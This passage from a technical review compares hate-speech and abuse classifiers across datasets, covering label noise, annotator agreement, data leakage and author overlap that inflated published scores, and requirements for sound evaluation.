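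The three rows for the combined network give the clearest comparison, because within each column the network and the test posts stay the same and only the training data change. Training the network on a different dataset from the one it is tested on lowers its score by 22 to 76 points, while choosing the wrong model in the first table lowers the score by at most 7. Of the 18 scores for models trained on one dataset and tested on another, only six are better than the score for flagging nothing, and the highest is 0.51.

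The network trained on Davidson's tweets scored only 0.11 on Wikipedia, so it must have flagged nearly every comment. About 11.7% of the Wikipedia comments are attacks. A program that flags all of them has a precision of 0.117 and a recall of 1 for attacks. Its F1 is therefore 0.21 for attacks and 0 for clean comments, which averages about 0.10. If the network had simply learned nothing useful about Wikipedia, its score should be closer to the 0.41 or so that a coin toss would earn.

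This could happen even if the network were fairly good at telling attacks from other comments. If it gave every clean comment a score of 0.7 and every attack 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 would flag them all, and its macro F1 would be 0.10 despite a perfect AUC of 1. The real network was surely much worse at separating them, but F1 at a fixed threshold doesn't measure how much worse, and Gröndahl and colleagues give no AUC for these tests. Wikipedia comments average 84 words and the tweets about 20, so a comment is far more likely to contain something that resembles a pattern of abuse, which may have raised all the scores. A site in this position could recover some of the loss with little effort by labelling a few hundred of its own comments and adjusting the threshold.

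Some of the fall also comes from differences in what the labels mean. When the researchers gave the models tweets that Davidson's annotators had called offensive but not hateful, the two trained on Wikipedia flagged 60% and 64% of them. These are false alarms by Davidson's definition, but Wulczyn's annotators were looking for personal attacks, which many crude insults are. The models trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets flagged 64% and 77%. The network trained on the tweets about refugees and Muslims flagged only 11%, because it had learned to associate unknown words with harmless posts, and on average it didn't recognise more than 40% of the words in a tweet.

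Gröndahl and colleagues recommended that future work focus on datasets instead of models. They also found that simple automatic changes to a post's text could get abuse past all the detectors, though the character-based ones were more resistant. Later studies have found that when detectors are trained on one dataset and tested on another, the drop in performance varies greatly with the pair; Yin and Zubiaga cite one study in which it ranged from 2 to 30 points.

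### Small gaps between models

Two other comparisons from 2018 tried more models on fewer datasets. *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (van Aken, Risch and colleagues, 2018) used Davidson's tweets and a larger collection of Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw had released for a competition. The Wikipedia collection has 223,549 comments and six labels that can overlap, from "toxic" (21,384 comments) down to "threat" (689).

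| System | Wikipedia, F1 | Wikipedia, AUC | Twitter, F1 | Twitter, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, words | 0.747 | 0.962 | 0.746 | 0.933 |
| Logistic regression, characters | 0.776 | 0.975 | 0.764 | 0.937 |
| CNN | 0.776 | 0.981 | 0.775 | 0.948 |
| Two-way LSTM | 0.777 | 0.981 | 0.783 | 0.953 |
| Two-way GRU with attention | 0.783 | 0.983 | 0.791 | 0.958 |
| Ensemble of all systems | 0.791 | 0.983 | 0.793 | 0.953 |

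*F1 is a macro average. Each network appears with the word embeddings that gave it the higher F1.*

On Wikipedia, the best network beat a regression on character n-grams by 0.7 points of F1. Switching the regression from words to characters gained 2.9 points, so the choice of features mattered more than the choice between regression and a neural network. On Twitter, the network's lead grew to 2.7 points. That lead didn't come from the hateful tweets, on which the regression scored 0.51 and a version of the attention network scored 0.49.

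The ensemble uses decision trees to combine the predictions of all the other systems. Combining them helps only if they make different mistakes, so van Aken and colleagues measured the correlation between the systems' predictions. The correlation between the attention network and the character regression was 0.84 on Wikipedia, 0.67 for threats alone and 0.92 on Twitter. They concluded that neural networks and simpler classifiers complement each other well.

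Systems of different types disagree, but so do systems of the same type. The correlation between the predictions of the CNN and the attention network was 0.85 on Wikipedia and 0.65 for threats. For the regression on words and the regression on characters, it was 0.83 and 0.69. The correlation between their errors could be quite different, because most comments are easy and any two decent systems will agree about those.

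In *Comparative Studies of Detecting Abusive Language on Twitter*, Lee, Yoon and Jung (2018) used Founta and colleagues' dataset of tweets labelled normal, spam, hateful or abusive. Twitter's rules allowed researchers to share only tweet IDs, so each team has to download the texts again. Lee and colleagues retrieved only 70,904 of the 99,996 tweets, mainly because users had deleted tweets or Twitter had suspended accounts. Two teams that report scores on the same dataset may therefore have used quite different tweets, and the missing ones probably include some of the worst abuse.

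| System | Weighted F1 | F1, spam | F1, hateful | F1, abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, characters | 0.740 | 0.306 | 0.129 | 0.822 |
| Logistic regression, characters | 0.783 | 0.457 | 0.283 | 0.860 |
| CNN, words | 0.783 | 0.418 | 0.263 | 0.879 |
| Two-way GRU, words | 0.804 | 0.547 | 0.287 | 0.887 |
| Two-way GRU with topic clusters | 0.805 | 0.551 | 0.302 | 0.887 |

The best logistic regression ties with the best plain CNN, and the best recurrent network leads both by 2.2 points. More than half of that lead comes from spam, which isn't abuse. On hateful tweets, every system scored below 0.31. The two hand-built systems in the table use the same features but differ by 4.3 points, about twice the gap between logistic regression and the best network. So asking whether "neural" or "traditional" methods are better on this dataset makes little sense without specifying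 which ones.

Character features had worked well on Yahoo's comments, but a character-level recurrent network classified almost every tweet as normal. Lee and colleagues blamed too few labelled tweets and too large an imbalance between the classes.

### Errors that may be correct answers

If very different models all stop at about the same score, something in the data may be limiting them. To find out what, van Aken and colleagues read through their ensemble's mistakes. The ensemble had missed 1,794 "toxic" Wikipedia comments and wrongly flagged 1,581 others as toxic, and they read a random 200 of each. On Twitter, they read all 55 hateful tweets it had missed and all 58 tweets it had wrongly flagged as hateful.

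| Type of error | Wikipedia | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed abuse** | | |
| Doubtful label | 23% | 9% |
| No swearword or common hate word | 50% | 18% |
| Rare, misspelled or slang words | 30% | 43% |
| Rhetorical question | 21% | 10% |
| Metaphor or comparison | 16% | 0% |
| Sarcasm or irony | 11% | 0% |
| **False alarms** | | |
| Doubtful label | 53% | 10% |
| Swearword in a harmless post | 60% | 77% |
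| Quotation of someone else's abuse | 17% | 8% |
| Rare, misspelled or slang words | 8% | 17% |

*A post can have several types of error.*

The researchers judged more than half of the false alarms on Wikipedia to be toxic comments that the annotators had labelled clean. The annotators also made the opposite mistake, for example by labelling a comment "toxic" when its writer was only telling someone never to call another editor "an idiot". If the samples are typical, about 1,250 of the ensemble's 3,375 errors on this label, or 37%, were comments with doubtful labels. No change of model in these comparisons came close to removing a third of the errors.

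That figure probably overstates the problem. The researchers reread only the comments for which the ensemble's prediction differed from the label. Some of the comments for which the two matched must have bad labels too, and correcting those would lower the ensemble's score. People also doubt a label more easily when they know that a good classifier predicted a different one.

Newer datasets still have this problem. HateXplain is a popular collection of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, each labeled hateful, offensive or normal. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a new model's prediction differed from the label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two specialists reviewed these posts and found 335 of the labels (56%) problematic, including "normal" labels on posts that demeaned an identity group. Their review has the same weakness,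 since they too looked only at posts where the model and the label differed.

### A winner that depends on the label

Models can rank differently depending on what they have to detect, even when the posts come from one source. *Contextual-Lexicon Approach for Abusive Language Detection* (Vargas, Góes and colleagues, 2021) compares classifiers on detecting offensive comments and on detecting hate speech, using 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments about politics. Half of the comments are offensive, and 727 of those are also hate speech.

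They also built a lexicon of 1,000 offensive terms and marked whether each term's meaning depends on context. The word for "useless" depends on context because it can describe a phone as well as a person. Their best feature set is the count of each word in the comment, with a lexicon term's count multiplied by 2 if the term depends on context and by 3 if it is offensive in any context.

| Classifier | Offensive | Hate speech, word counts only | Hate speech, with lexicon weights |
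|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| LSTM | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| fastText, best version | 0.88 | 0.83 | – |
| BERT | 0.86 | 0.70 | – |

*Average F1 over the two classes. The "offensive" scores of the first four classifiers include the lexicon weights. fastText and BERT did not use the lexicon.*

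Naive Bayes, one of the simplest classifiers in use, treats every word as separate evidence. It ties for first place on offensive comments but falls to fourth on hate speech, where the multilayer perceptron ranks first. BERT trails the leader by 2 points on offensive comments and by 15 on hate speech.

In the hate speech columns, the four classifiers that used plain word counts score within a point of one another. Adding the lexicon raises their scores by 12 to 20 points, so information about the vocabulary mattered far more than the choice among these four. BERT, which did not have the lexicon, outscores all four when they don't have it either.

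However, Vargas and colleagues drew the lexicon from the same 7,000 comments that they used for testing, so the weights may reflect information about the test comments that a site would not have about future ones. To balance the classes for hate speech, they also cut the data to 1,454 comments, which is very little for fine-tuning BERT. The comparison is good evidence that rankings can change with the label, but not that a lexicon beats BERT.

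### How often people agree

A classifier can't consistently match labels that people assigned inconsistently. Nobata and colleagues asked trained Yahoo staff to label several thousand comments as abusive or clean, then paid crowd-workers 2 cents a comment to do the same job. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.843 among the staff and 0.401 among the crowd-workers. This looks like a strong argument for employing trained raters.

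The difference in raw agreement is much smaller, 0.922 to 0.867. Rearranging the formula for kappa shows why:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − κ) / (1 − κ)

For the staff, this gives a chance agreement of 0.50, as expected when about half of the comments are labelled "abusive". For the crowd-workers it gives 0.78, which corresponds to about 13%. Each disagreement therefore lowers the crowd-workers' kappa more. With the same raw agreement and a chance agreement of 0.50, their kappa would have been about 0.73. They might well have agreed less often if more of the comments had been abusive, so the training probably did help, but by less than the two kappas suggest.

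Neither group agreed well on whether abuse was hate speech, other derogatory language or profanity. Kappa was 0.456 for the staff and 0.213 for the crowd-workers. Annotators for many datasets have to make this sort of distinction.

Agreement can be even lower between separate projects. In 2016 Waseem published a second set of labelled tweets, some of which were already in Waseem and Hovy's collection. On the tweets the two sets shared, the labels agreed with a kappa of only 0.14. A classifier that reproduced the first set of labels perfectly would therefore also get 0.14 against the second, and any change that raised that figure would make it less accurate on the first.

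Classifiers also score lower on text that annotators disagree about. Nobata and colleagues' classifier did far worse on such comments. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports a similar pattern in HateXplain, where annotators disagreed about 68% of the offensive posts but only 36% of the normal ones. Accuracy was 22 points lower on disputed posts than on agreed ones. The gap persisted under all three training methods, so using the same labels more cleverly did not close it.

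Better labels can improve detection more than a better model does. Relabelling some of the comments from Gazzetta raised the AUC of Pavlopoulos and colleagues' GRU by about twice as much as switching from character n-grams to the GRU had.

### Whether newer models are also equal

The similar performance of models in 2018 is weak evidence about later ones. Apart from some word embeddings, the 2018 models learned everything from the labelled posts. If those posts limited their performance, we would expect them all to do about equally well, and a model that had also learned from other text to do better. The results in Gröndahl and colleagues' first table are therefore consistent with the view that pretraining helps.

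Gröndahl and colleagues did try one early language model pretrained on Wikipedia, ULMFiT. It scored 0.62, 0.75 and 0.80 on three Twitter datasets, below the best earlier results of 0.66, 0.84 and 0.86. They called this result preliminary, and it did not hold for later models such as the BERT family, which led in Malik and colleagues' comparison.

A recent test suggests that how much the model matters depends on what makes a dataset difficult. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, gave several language models a definition of hate speech and no training examples. They compared these with an n-gram regression and with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, both trained on labelled posts. On HateXplain's three classes, the regression scored 0.639, DistilBERT 0.629 and GPT-6 Sol, a large commercial model, 0.604. Sol's main error was classifying 42% of the offensive posts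 as hateful.

On a dataset called Dynamic the order was reversed. Sol scored 0.897 without training, while DistilBERT scored 0.803 after training on 28,000 of the dataset's own texts. People wrote these texts specifically to fool classifiers, often by changing a word or two so that the correct label flipped. Understanding the sentence is most of the task there, and a stronger model helps a lot. In HateXplain, much of the task is to guess where a particular group of annotators drew the line between offensive and hateful, and their labels are the best guide to that. (Sol may have seen some of the public test texts during training, but that applies to both datasets.)

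Giving a model a written definition didn't replace the labels. Paschalides and colleagues made 28 comparisons of the same model with and without the dataset's own definition. Adding the definition significantly improved performance in eight comparisons and significantly reduced it in another eight. Annotators evidently depart from their guidelines, either by applying unstated standards or by not applying the stated ones.

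The choice of model can still change scores as much as anything in Gröndahl and colleagues' tables. On comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, two sizes of an open model, Qwen3.5, received the same definition and question. The larger model scored 0.72. The smaller one flagged almost everything, as the Twitter-trained network had on Wikipedia, and scored 0.22, below the 0.43 for flagging nothing. Pretraining doesn't remove the dependence on training data, since DistilBERT lost up to 54 points on datasets it hadn't trained on.

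### An experiment that would separate the two

Accuracy can vary more between datasets than between models without showing that better training data would help. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026), accuracy on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront ranges from 89.7% for TF-IDF to 93.2% for the best language model. On another collection, the same two systems score 65.5% and 75.7%. Scores differ far more between the datasets than between the models, but this may only be because one test is harder or has more even classes.

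A simple way to write the problem down is

score = average + M + D + T + interactions

where M is the effect of the model, D that of the training data and T that of the test set. In Gröndahl and colleagues' first table, the training and test posts always come from the same dataset, so D and T change together and nobody can tell them apart. Their second table changes D and T separately, but it includes only six of the 16 possible pairs of model and training set.

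Researchers have since filled in parts of the design:

- *DefVerify* (2024) kept one BERT-type model and altered its training set. Cutting the number of posts made little difference. Reducing hate speech to 10% of them clearly hurt performance on other datasets, though this also left the model with far fewer posts in total.
- Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, trained the same language models on single datasets and on 13 combined. Every single dataset did more than 10 points worse overall. The combined set was larger, however, and it included training posts from the same sources as every test set.
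- A 2021 study, which *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (2023) summarises, trained 1,698 classifiers and found that performance on new datasets depended on the model as well as the data.

Nasir, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and Finetuning*, attempted nearly the full design, with nine datasets, two language models and a regression to estimate the effect of each factor. Nearly all their scores are above 0.95, even across datasets, which leaves almost no differences to explain. Reviewers suspected that the training and test posts overlapped, and three months later the researchers could not reproduce their own results.

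A sound test of whether data matter more than the model would train every model on every dataset and evaluate it on all of them, with equal numbers of posts and equal shares of abuse in each dataset. It would repeat each training run several times, because small differences can come from chance, and report AUC as well as F1, so that a badly placed threshold isn't mistaken for a failure to recognise abuse.

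Even this would not separate the effect of the posts from that of the labels, since a new dataset changes the topics, writers and definition all at once. Paschalides and colleagues suggest evaluating the same texts under several definitions, with a separate label for each criterion. For example, the same people could label one set of posts twice, first by Davidson's rules and then by Waseem and Hovy's. If a classifier trained on the first set of labels did badly on the second, the cause would be the definition, because the posts would be identical. If it did badly on new posts labelled by Davidson's rules, the cause would be the topics or the vocabulary, where a pretrained model should have the greatest advantage.

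With four models, four collections and two definitions, the experiment would require training 32 classifiers, not counting repeat runs. Labelling 10,000 posts from each collection under both definitions, with three people per post, would take 240,000 judgments. At the 2 cents per judgment that Yahoo paid its crowd-workers, the labels would cost $4,800, though labels from trained raters would cost considerably more.

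## How flawed tests inflated the reported gains

A test score predicts how a classifier will do on new posts only if the test posts were new to it. In 2017 and 2018, two teams reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% on Waseem and Hovy's tweet dataset, where other neural networks scored around 80%. Both teams had let information about the test tweets into training, apparently by accident.

### Boosted trees and an F1 of 93

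Badjatiya, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Tweets*, built their best classifier in two stages. They first trained an LSTM to label tweets as racist, sexist or neither. Each word's embedding began as 200 random numbers, which training adjusted along with the network's other weights. They then discarded the rest of the network and represented each tweet by the average of its words' embeddings. Finally, they trained gradient-boosted decision trees to classify the tweets from these averages. Boosting adds small trees one at a time, each fitted to correct the errors left by the earlier ones.

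| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, character n-grams | 75.3 |
| Support vector machine, TF-IDF | 81.6 |
| LSTM alone, random starting embeddings | 80.4 |
| LSTM alone, GloVe starting embeddings | 80.8 |
| LSTM embeddings and boosted trees, GloVe start | 84.8 |
| LSTM embeddings and boosted trees, random start | 93.0 |

*Weighted averages, in percent.*

The researchers reported a lead of about 18 points over n-gram methods. That is their lead over the method in the first row, whose precision and recall (72.9% and 77.8%) match the figures that *Hate Speech Detection in Roman Urdu* (2021) lists for Waseem and Hovy's original experiment. The researchers may have copied this result instead of running the method themselves. Their lead over the TF-IDF classifier was 11 points.

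The LSTM alone did no better than TF-IDF, so the whole lead came from averaging its embeddings and adding decision trees. This is odd because averaging discards word order, and capturing word order is the main reason to use an LSTM. Random starting values also beat GloVe by 8 points, which is odd because GloVe had already been trained on other tweets.

Both oddities have the same explanation. Badjatiya and colleagues trained the embeddings on all the labelled tweets and held out test tweets only when they trained the trees. Suppose an invented hashtag, #backtothebench, occurs in only one tweet, which is labelled sexist and later becomes a test tweet. Training the LSTM on that tweet shifts the hashtag's embedding in whatever direction makes "sexist" more probable. The trees learn from other tweets that an average shifted in this direction usually indicates sexism, so they can use the hashtag's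 embedding to infer the test tweet's label. In a proper test, the hashtag would still have its random starting numbers, which contain no information about the label.

In *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection*, Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2019) noticed the problem while rebuilding the system. In their version, GloVe embeddings were a better starting point than random ones, and they suggested that the original system's random embeddings had overfitted to the test tweets.

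Arango, Pérez and Poblete published the full audit in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019). They ran the released code unchanged and got a macro F1 of 93.1%. When they learned the embeddings from only the training tweets and changed nothing else, macro F1 fell to 73.1%. F1 fell from 94.0% to 70.2% on racist tweets and from 89.3% to 60.9% on sexist ones, and the system now missed more than half of the sexist tweets.

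The drop looks a little smaller on the measure that Badjatiya and colleagues used. The corrected system has a weighted F1 of about 81% (Arango and colleagues call it a micro average, but the figures fit a weighted one), roughly the same as the TF-IDF classifier and the LSTM without decision trees. The comparison is approximate because Twitter users had deleted some of the tweets by the time of the audit, but the 11-point lead no longer appears.

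### Copies on both sides of the split

Agrawal and Awekar (2018) reported the other high score in *Deep Learning for Detecting Cyberbullying Across Multiple Social Media Platforms*. They trained neural networks on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, Wikipedia comments and posts from Formspring, a question-and-answer site popular with teenagers. Abusive posts were a minority in all three datasets, so the researchers included each abusive post three times. This legitimate technique, called oversampling, has the same effect as tripling the penalty for errors on those posts.

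| Posts to detect | Best single-word classifier | Neural network | Neural network, abusive posts tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formspring, bullying | 49 | 51 | 91 |
| Twitter, racism | 77 | 76 | 96 |
| Twitter, sexism | 76 | 65 | 93 |
| Wikipedia, personal attacks | 73 | 76 | 88 |

*F1 in percent. The network is a two-way LSTM with attention, with whichever starting embeddings gave the highest F1.*

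Agrawal and Awekar concluded that neural networks outperform older methods. Without the tripling, their figures show the two roughly tied on three rows, and older methods using single words clearly ahead on sexism. They reported tripled results only for the networks, so the comparison would have been unfair even if the tripling had worked as described.

According to the article, the researchers repeated the abusive posts "in the training data", but Arango and colleagues found that the code tripled these posts before splitting the data into training and test sets. Copies of the same tweet could therefore appear in both sets.

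How bad is this? Suppose that each copy has a 15% chance of going into the test set. The chance that a hateful tweet ends up with copies on both sides is

1 − 0.85³ − 0.15³ ≈ 0.38

Arango and colleagues used this figure to calculate how well a hypothetical program would do if it flagged a test tweet only when the same tweet was in the training set. It would catch 38% of the hateful tweets in the test set and reach a macro F1 of 66% without learning anything about hate speech.

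This greatly understates the leak. The 38% is a share of all the distinct hateful tweets, and most of these have no copy in the test set at all, so the program can't miss them there. For a copy that is already in the test set, the relevant question is whether at least one of its two twins went into training. The chance of that is

1 − 0.15² ≈ 0.98

If 1,000 distinct hateful tweets each appear three times, about 450 of the 3,000 copies go into the test set, and about 440 of those have an identical copy in the training set. A program that only memorised the training tweets would catch 98% of the hateful copies in the test set with no false alarms, for a macro F1 of about 99%. Memorisation was therefore enough to produce the published score. When Arango and colleagues reran the original code, its recall was 96% on racist tweets and 97% on sexist ones, about what one would expect from a network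 that had memorised most of the copies.

Splitting the tweets before tripling the hateful ones lowered macro F1 from 94.5% to 79.6%. F1 was 75.0% for racism and 75.5% for sexism, slightly below the single-word classifiers' scores without oversampling. Tripling may still have helped with sexism, where the network had scored at most 65% without it.

### Two prolific authors

Even a test without leaked labels can be too easy. Two accounts wrote 65% of the hateful tweets that Arango and colleagues could still download. One wrote 96% of the racist tweets and the other wrote 44% of the sexist ones. Wiegand and colleagues, who had more of the original tweets, found an even greater imbalance, with one account behind 99% of the racist tweets and two behind more than 70% of the sexist ones. If tweets from these accounts are in both the training and test sets, a classifier can score well by learning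 their users' favourite subjects and phrases.

Arango and colleagues imagined a program that recognises the two accounts, labels everything from one as racist and everything from the other as sexist, and labels all other tweets harmless. They put its F1 at 87%. Weighting the average by class size does give 87%, while the macro average is about 84%. Either way, the program would beat the corrected scores of both neural networks, provided that the two accounts never posted anything harmless.

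To prevent this shortcut, Arango and colleagues split the tweets so that no user had tweets in both sets. They merged racism and sexism into one hateful class and averaged the results over three such splits. They also trained both networks on all the tweets and tested them on 9,000 from HatEval.

| System | Original procedure | Leak removed | Authors kept apart | Tested on HatEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
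| Badjatiya and colleagues | 93.1 | 73.1 | 43.9 | 47.5 |
| Agrawal and Awekar | 94.5 | 79.6 | 34.9 | 47.2 |

*Macro F1 in percent. The first two columns have three classes and the last two have two.*

Agrawal and Awekar's network caught only 3.5% of the hateful tweets when no user's tweets appeared in both the training and test data. It scored 34.9%, about the same as a program that flags every tweet (34%) or none (32%).

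Some of this collapse probably comes from how the tweets were divided. With so few prolific authors, moving one of them from training to testing changes the share of hateful tweets in both sets. In two of the three divisions, about 27% of the training tweets were hateful, compared with 59% and 66% of the test tweets. A network trained on mostly clean tweets will miss many hateful ones in such a test, even if it usually scores hateful tweets higher than clean ones.

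Chaudhry and Lease (2020), in *You Are What You Tweet*, later found a smaller drop when they tested the corrected version of Badjatiya and colleagues' system with ten-fold cross-validation. Ensuring that no author's tweets appeared in both the training and test data lowered its macro F1 on Waseem and Hovy's dataset from 80.3% to 61.1%. This test covered only sexism, because nearly all the racist tweets had disappeared from Twitter by then. On Davidson and colleagues' tweets, the same precaution lowered the score only from 69.9% to 68.8%. Not every dataset has the skewed authorship that is a serious defect of Waseem and Hovy's.

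### Rereading the gains from author profiles

Several teams had meanwhile tried to improve detection by telling the classifier who wrote each tweet. Mishra and colleagues drew a network of 1,836 authors from Waseem and Hovy's dataset and linked any two if one followed the other on Twitter. A method called node2vec then gave each author v a list of 200 numbers, chosen to maximise

Σ_v log P(N(v) | v)

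where N(v) is a sample of the authors near v in the network. People in the same circle end up with similar numbers. The researchers appended an author's numbers to the character n-gram counts of each of their tweets. In their later survey, Mishra and colleagues report that this raised F1 from 72.1% to 82.8% on sexism and from 72.3% to 75.1% on racism.

In *Leveraging Intra-User and Inter-User Representation Learning for Automated Hate Speech Detection*, Qian, ElSherief and colleagues (2018) ran one LSTM over the poster's recent tweets and another over similar tweets by other people. F1 rose from 70.3% to 77.4%.

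Both teams tested their systems only on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. Wiegand and colleagues pointed out that author information is bound to look useful when so few people wrote the abuse, and that it should be less predictive on a real site. The 200 numbers that represent an author can identify that person to the classifier. If the training data contains hundreds of sexist tweets with the same numbers, the classifier can label the next one sexist almost without using its text.

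The results for racism don't entirely fit this explanation. All the racist tweets that Mishra and colleagues could download came from five accounts. If the profile had identified the most prolific account, and that account had posted only racist tweets, F1 on racism should have approached 98%, but it reached only 75%. Either the account also posted many harmless tweets, in which case Arango and colleagues' imaginary program would do worse than they calculated, or its profile wasn't distinctive. The latter could be because about 400 authors had no links to anyone else and so shared a profile made of zeros.

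Chaudhry and Lease's experiment gives a better idea of how much an author's identity matters. They added the average embedding of each author's latest 20 tweets to the corrected system and tested it with and without authors shared between the training and test data.

| Dataset | Authors in both sets: text only | With history | Authors kept apart: text only | With history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 80.3 | 87.6 | 61.1 | 63.6 |
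| Davidson and colleagues | 69.9 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 68.6 |

*Macro F1, in percent.*

On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the gain from using people's past tweets shrank from 7.3 points to 2.5 when the test tweets came from people who were not in the training data. About two-thirds of the gain therefore depended on having the same people in both training and test data. On Davidson and colleagues' tweets, adding past tweets made no difference, though more than a quarter of the tweets in that dataset came from people with five or fewer past tweets available.

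Other information about users shows a similar pattern. *The Effects of User Features on Twitter Hate Speech Detection* (Fehn Unsvåg and Gambäck, 2018) added each user's gender, follower counts, activity and profile settings to a logistic regression that used n-grams. Average F1 rose from 83% to 86% on Waseem and Hovy's English tweets but did not change on a Portuguese or a German dataset. An exact follower count identifies a user almost as well as a name, so the classifier could have used it to recognize the prolific accounts. But Fehn Unsvåg and Gambäck thought the difference was mainly due to size, because the English dataset was by far the largest.

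Sites may still have reason to consider a user's record. Chaudhry and Lease argue that people who post hate speech often do so again, and that companies already have the history. But testing this idea requires later posts by many repeat offenders, and a random sample of tweets by two of them can't show whether it works.

### An attempted repair

Arango and colleagues also tried to fix the dataset. They kept at most 250 tweets per author in each class, which left 5,576 tweets, and added the hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' collection. The new dataset had 7,006 tweets, 2,920 of them hateful. When no author appeared in both the training and test data, the two systems reached macro F1 scores of 78.4% and 75.8% on it. They then retrained both systems on the new dataset and tested them on HatEval again.

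| System and training data | Hateful tweets flagged | Clean tweets flagged | F1, hateful | F1, clean | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badjatiya and colleagues, original | 12.5 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 73.9 | 47.5 |
| Badjatiya and colleagues, repaired | 64.4 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Agrawal and Awekar, original | 13.2 | 6.5 | 21.6 | 72.9 | 47.2 |
| Agrawal and Awekar, repaired | 87.3 | 67.5 | 62.3 | 45.9 | 54.1 |
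| *Flag every tweet* | 100 | 100 | 59.2 | 0 | 29.6 |

*All figures are percentages. The last row follows from the share of hateful tweets, 42%.*

Arango and colleagues emphasised that F1 on hateful tweets more than doubled with half as much training data. However, F1 on clean tweets fell by 23 and 27 points, and accuracy fell from 61% to 52% for the first system and from 60% to 56% for the second. Flagging every tweet would have given a higher F1 on hateful tweets than the first system's 52.8%.

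The repair seems to have done little for that system except make it flag more tweets. It flagged hateful tweets 8 percentage points more often than clean ones before the repair and 7 points more often afterwards. For the second system, the difference grew from 7 points to 20, a real improvement, but it still flagged two-thirds of clean posts, so a site could hardly use it.

The scores of 78.4% and 75.8% on the repaired dataset are also suspect. Nearly half of its hateful tweets came from Davidson and colleagues, but none of its clean tweets did. Davidson and colleagues had collected tweets by searching for words from a hate lexicon, so a classifier could get many answers right by recognising which collection a tweet came from. Capping the number of tweets per author was sensible, but the added tweets probably introduced this new shortcut.

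### Football as a sign of abuse

How a team searches for posts can also make a test too easy. Wiegand and colleagues ran fastText, a simple neural classifier that averages word embeddings, on six datasets and measured how many of the abusive posts in each contained a word from a lexicon of abuse. Macro F1 was 87% or 88% on datasets where most did, such as the Wikipedia dataset and Founta and colleagues' tweets. It was 70% and 72% on two datasets where 33% and 51% did. They became suspicious of Waseem and Hovy's dataset because the classifier scored 80.5% on it, although only 44% of its abusive posts contained such a word.

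To find out what it had learned, they ranked words by pointwise mutual information with the abusive class:

PMI(w) = log (share of abusive posts among those containing w / share of abusive posts overall)

About 35% of the tweets in this version of the dataset were abusive, so a word that appeared in abusive tweets 95% of the time would score log(0.95 / 0.35), or about 1. The ten highest-scoring words in Founta and colleagues' tweets were insults and obscenities. The top ten in Waseem and Hovy's tweets included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because the search had returned many sexist tweets about women presenting football and few harmless tweets about the game.

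Wiegand and colleagues then collected 500 random tweets containing "football" or "sport" and ran the classifier on them. It flagged 70% as abusive, but at most 5% of the 500 were, so at least 325 of its 350 flags were wrong.

Removing 25 such topic words from the dataset lowered F1 from 80.5% to 74.7%, and removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3%. Both sets are small parts of the vocabulary, and the researchers expected that other misleading words remained. In Warner and Hirschberg's paragraphs, "Hollywood" was among the strongest signs of antisemitism, and nearly 80% of mentions of "Jew" were in abusive passages. A classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored only 53% to 62% on the other five collections, while one trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets scored 85% on Wikipedia. Collecting data with a search that starts from a random sample seems to harm performance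 on other datasets much less.

### Whether n-grams would have done better

The audit can't establish that the older methods were as good as neural networks, because Arango and colleagues put no n-gram classifier through the same tests. A regression on character n-grams would also learn that "football" predicts sexism and pick up a prolific author's habits, so its performance might fall just as far on text from new authors.

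The closest available comparison is with the simple word-based classifiers in the two original articles, which score about the same as the corrected networks. But those classifiers were tested on slightly different sets of tweets, with the same users in training and testing. Arango and colleagues also kept both networks' original settings, such as size and training time, and retuning them might have recovered a few points. Still, the audit shows that the two largest published gains over n-grams on this dataset were mostly measurement errors. The smaller gains that other teams reported on the same tweets could be real, but those teams didn't separate users between training and testing either.

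The corrections were slow to reach other researchers. Two years after the audit, *Hate Speech Detection in Roman Urdu* still listed the F1 of 0.93 in its table of earlier work, a few rows from Waseem and Hovy's 0.74.

### Requirements for a sound comparison

Most of these problems are cheap to prevent. A team comparing classifiers should:

- **Split the posts first.** Anything that learns from labels, including embeddings, should use only the training posts. Oversampling comes after the split, and copies and retweets of a post stay on the same side.
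- **Keep authors apart,** with a similar share of abuse in each part. If a system uses people's history, the test should consist of their later posts, with a separate score for users it has never seen.
- **Treat every system alike.** The older methods should run on the same posts, with the same oversampling and as much tuning, because scores copied from earlier articles may come from different data.
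- **Report what trivial programs would score,** such as one that flags everything.
- **Check which words predict each class.** If "football" is near the top, Wiegand and colleagues recommend adding random posts that contain it, and limiting the number of posts per author.
- **Test on a separately collected dataset,** and describe how it differs. Wich, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets*, note that collections vary in platform, sampling and labelling scheme, any of which could lower a score.

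Researchers can't keep authors apart if a dataset doesn't show which posts share an author, and many datasets don't. When Arango and colleagues asked HatEval's organisers for this information, the organisers refused, citing European privacy law and arguing that detection should focus on language, not users. Replacing each username with a random number would let other teams separate authors without naming them, although anyone who found one of the tweets online could still work out who had written the others with the same number.

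## Abuse without abusive words

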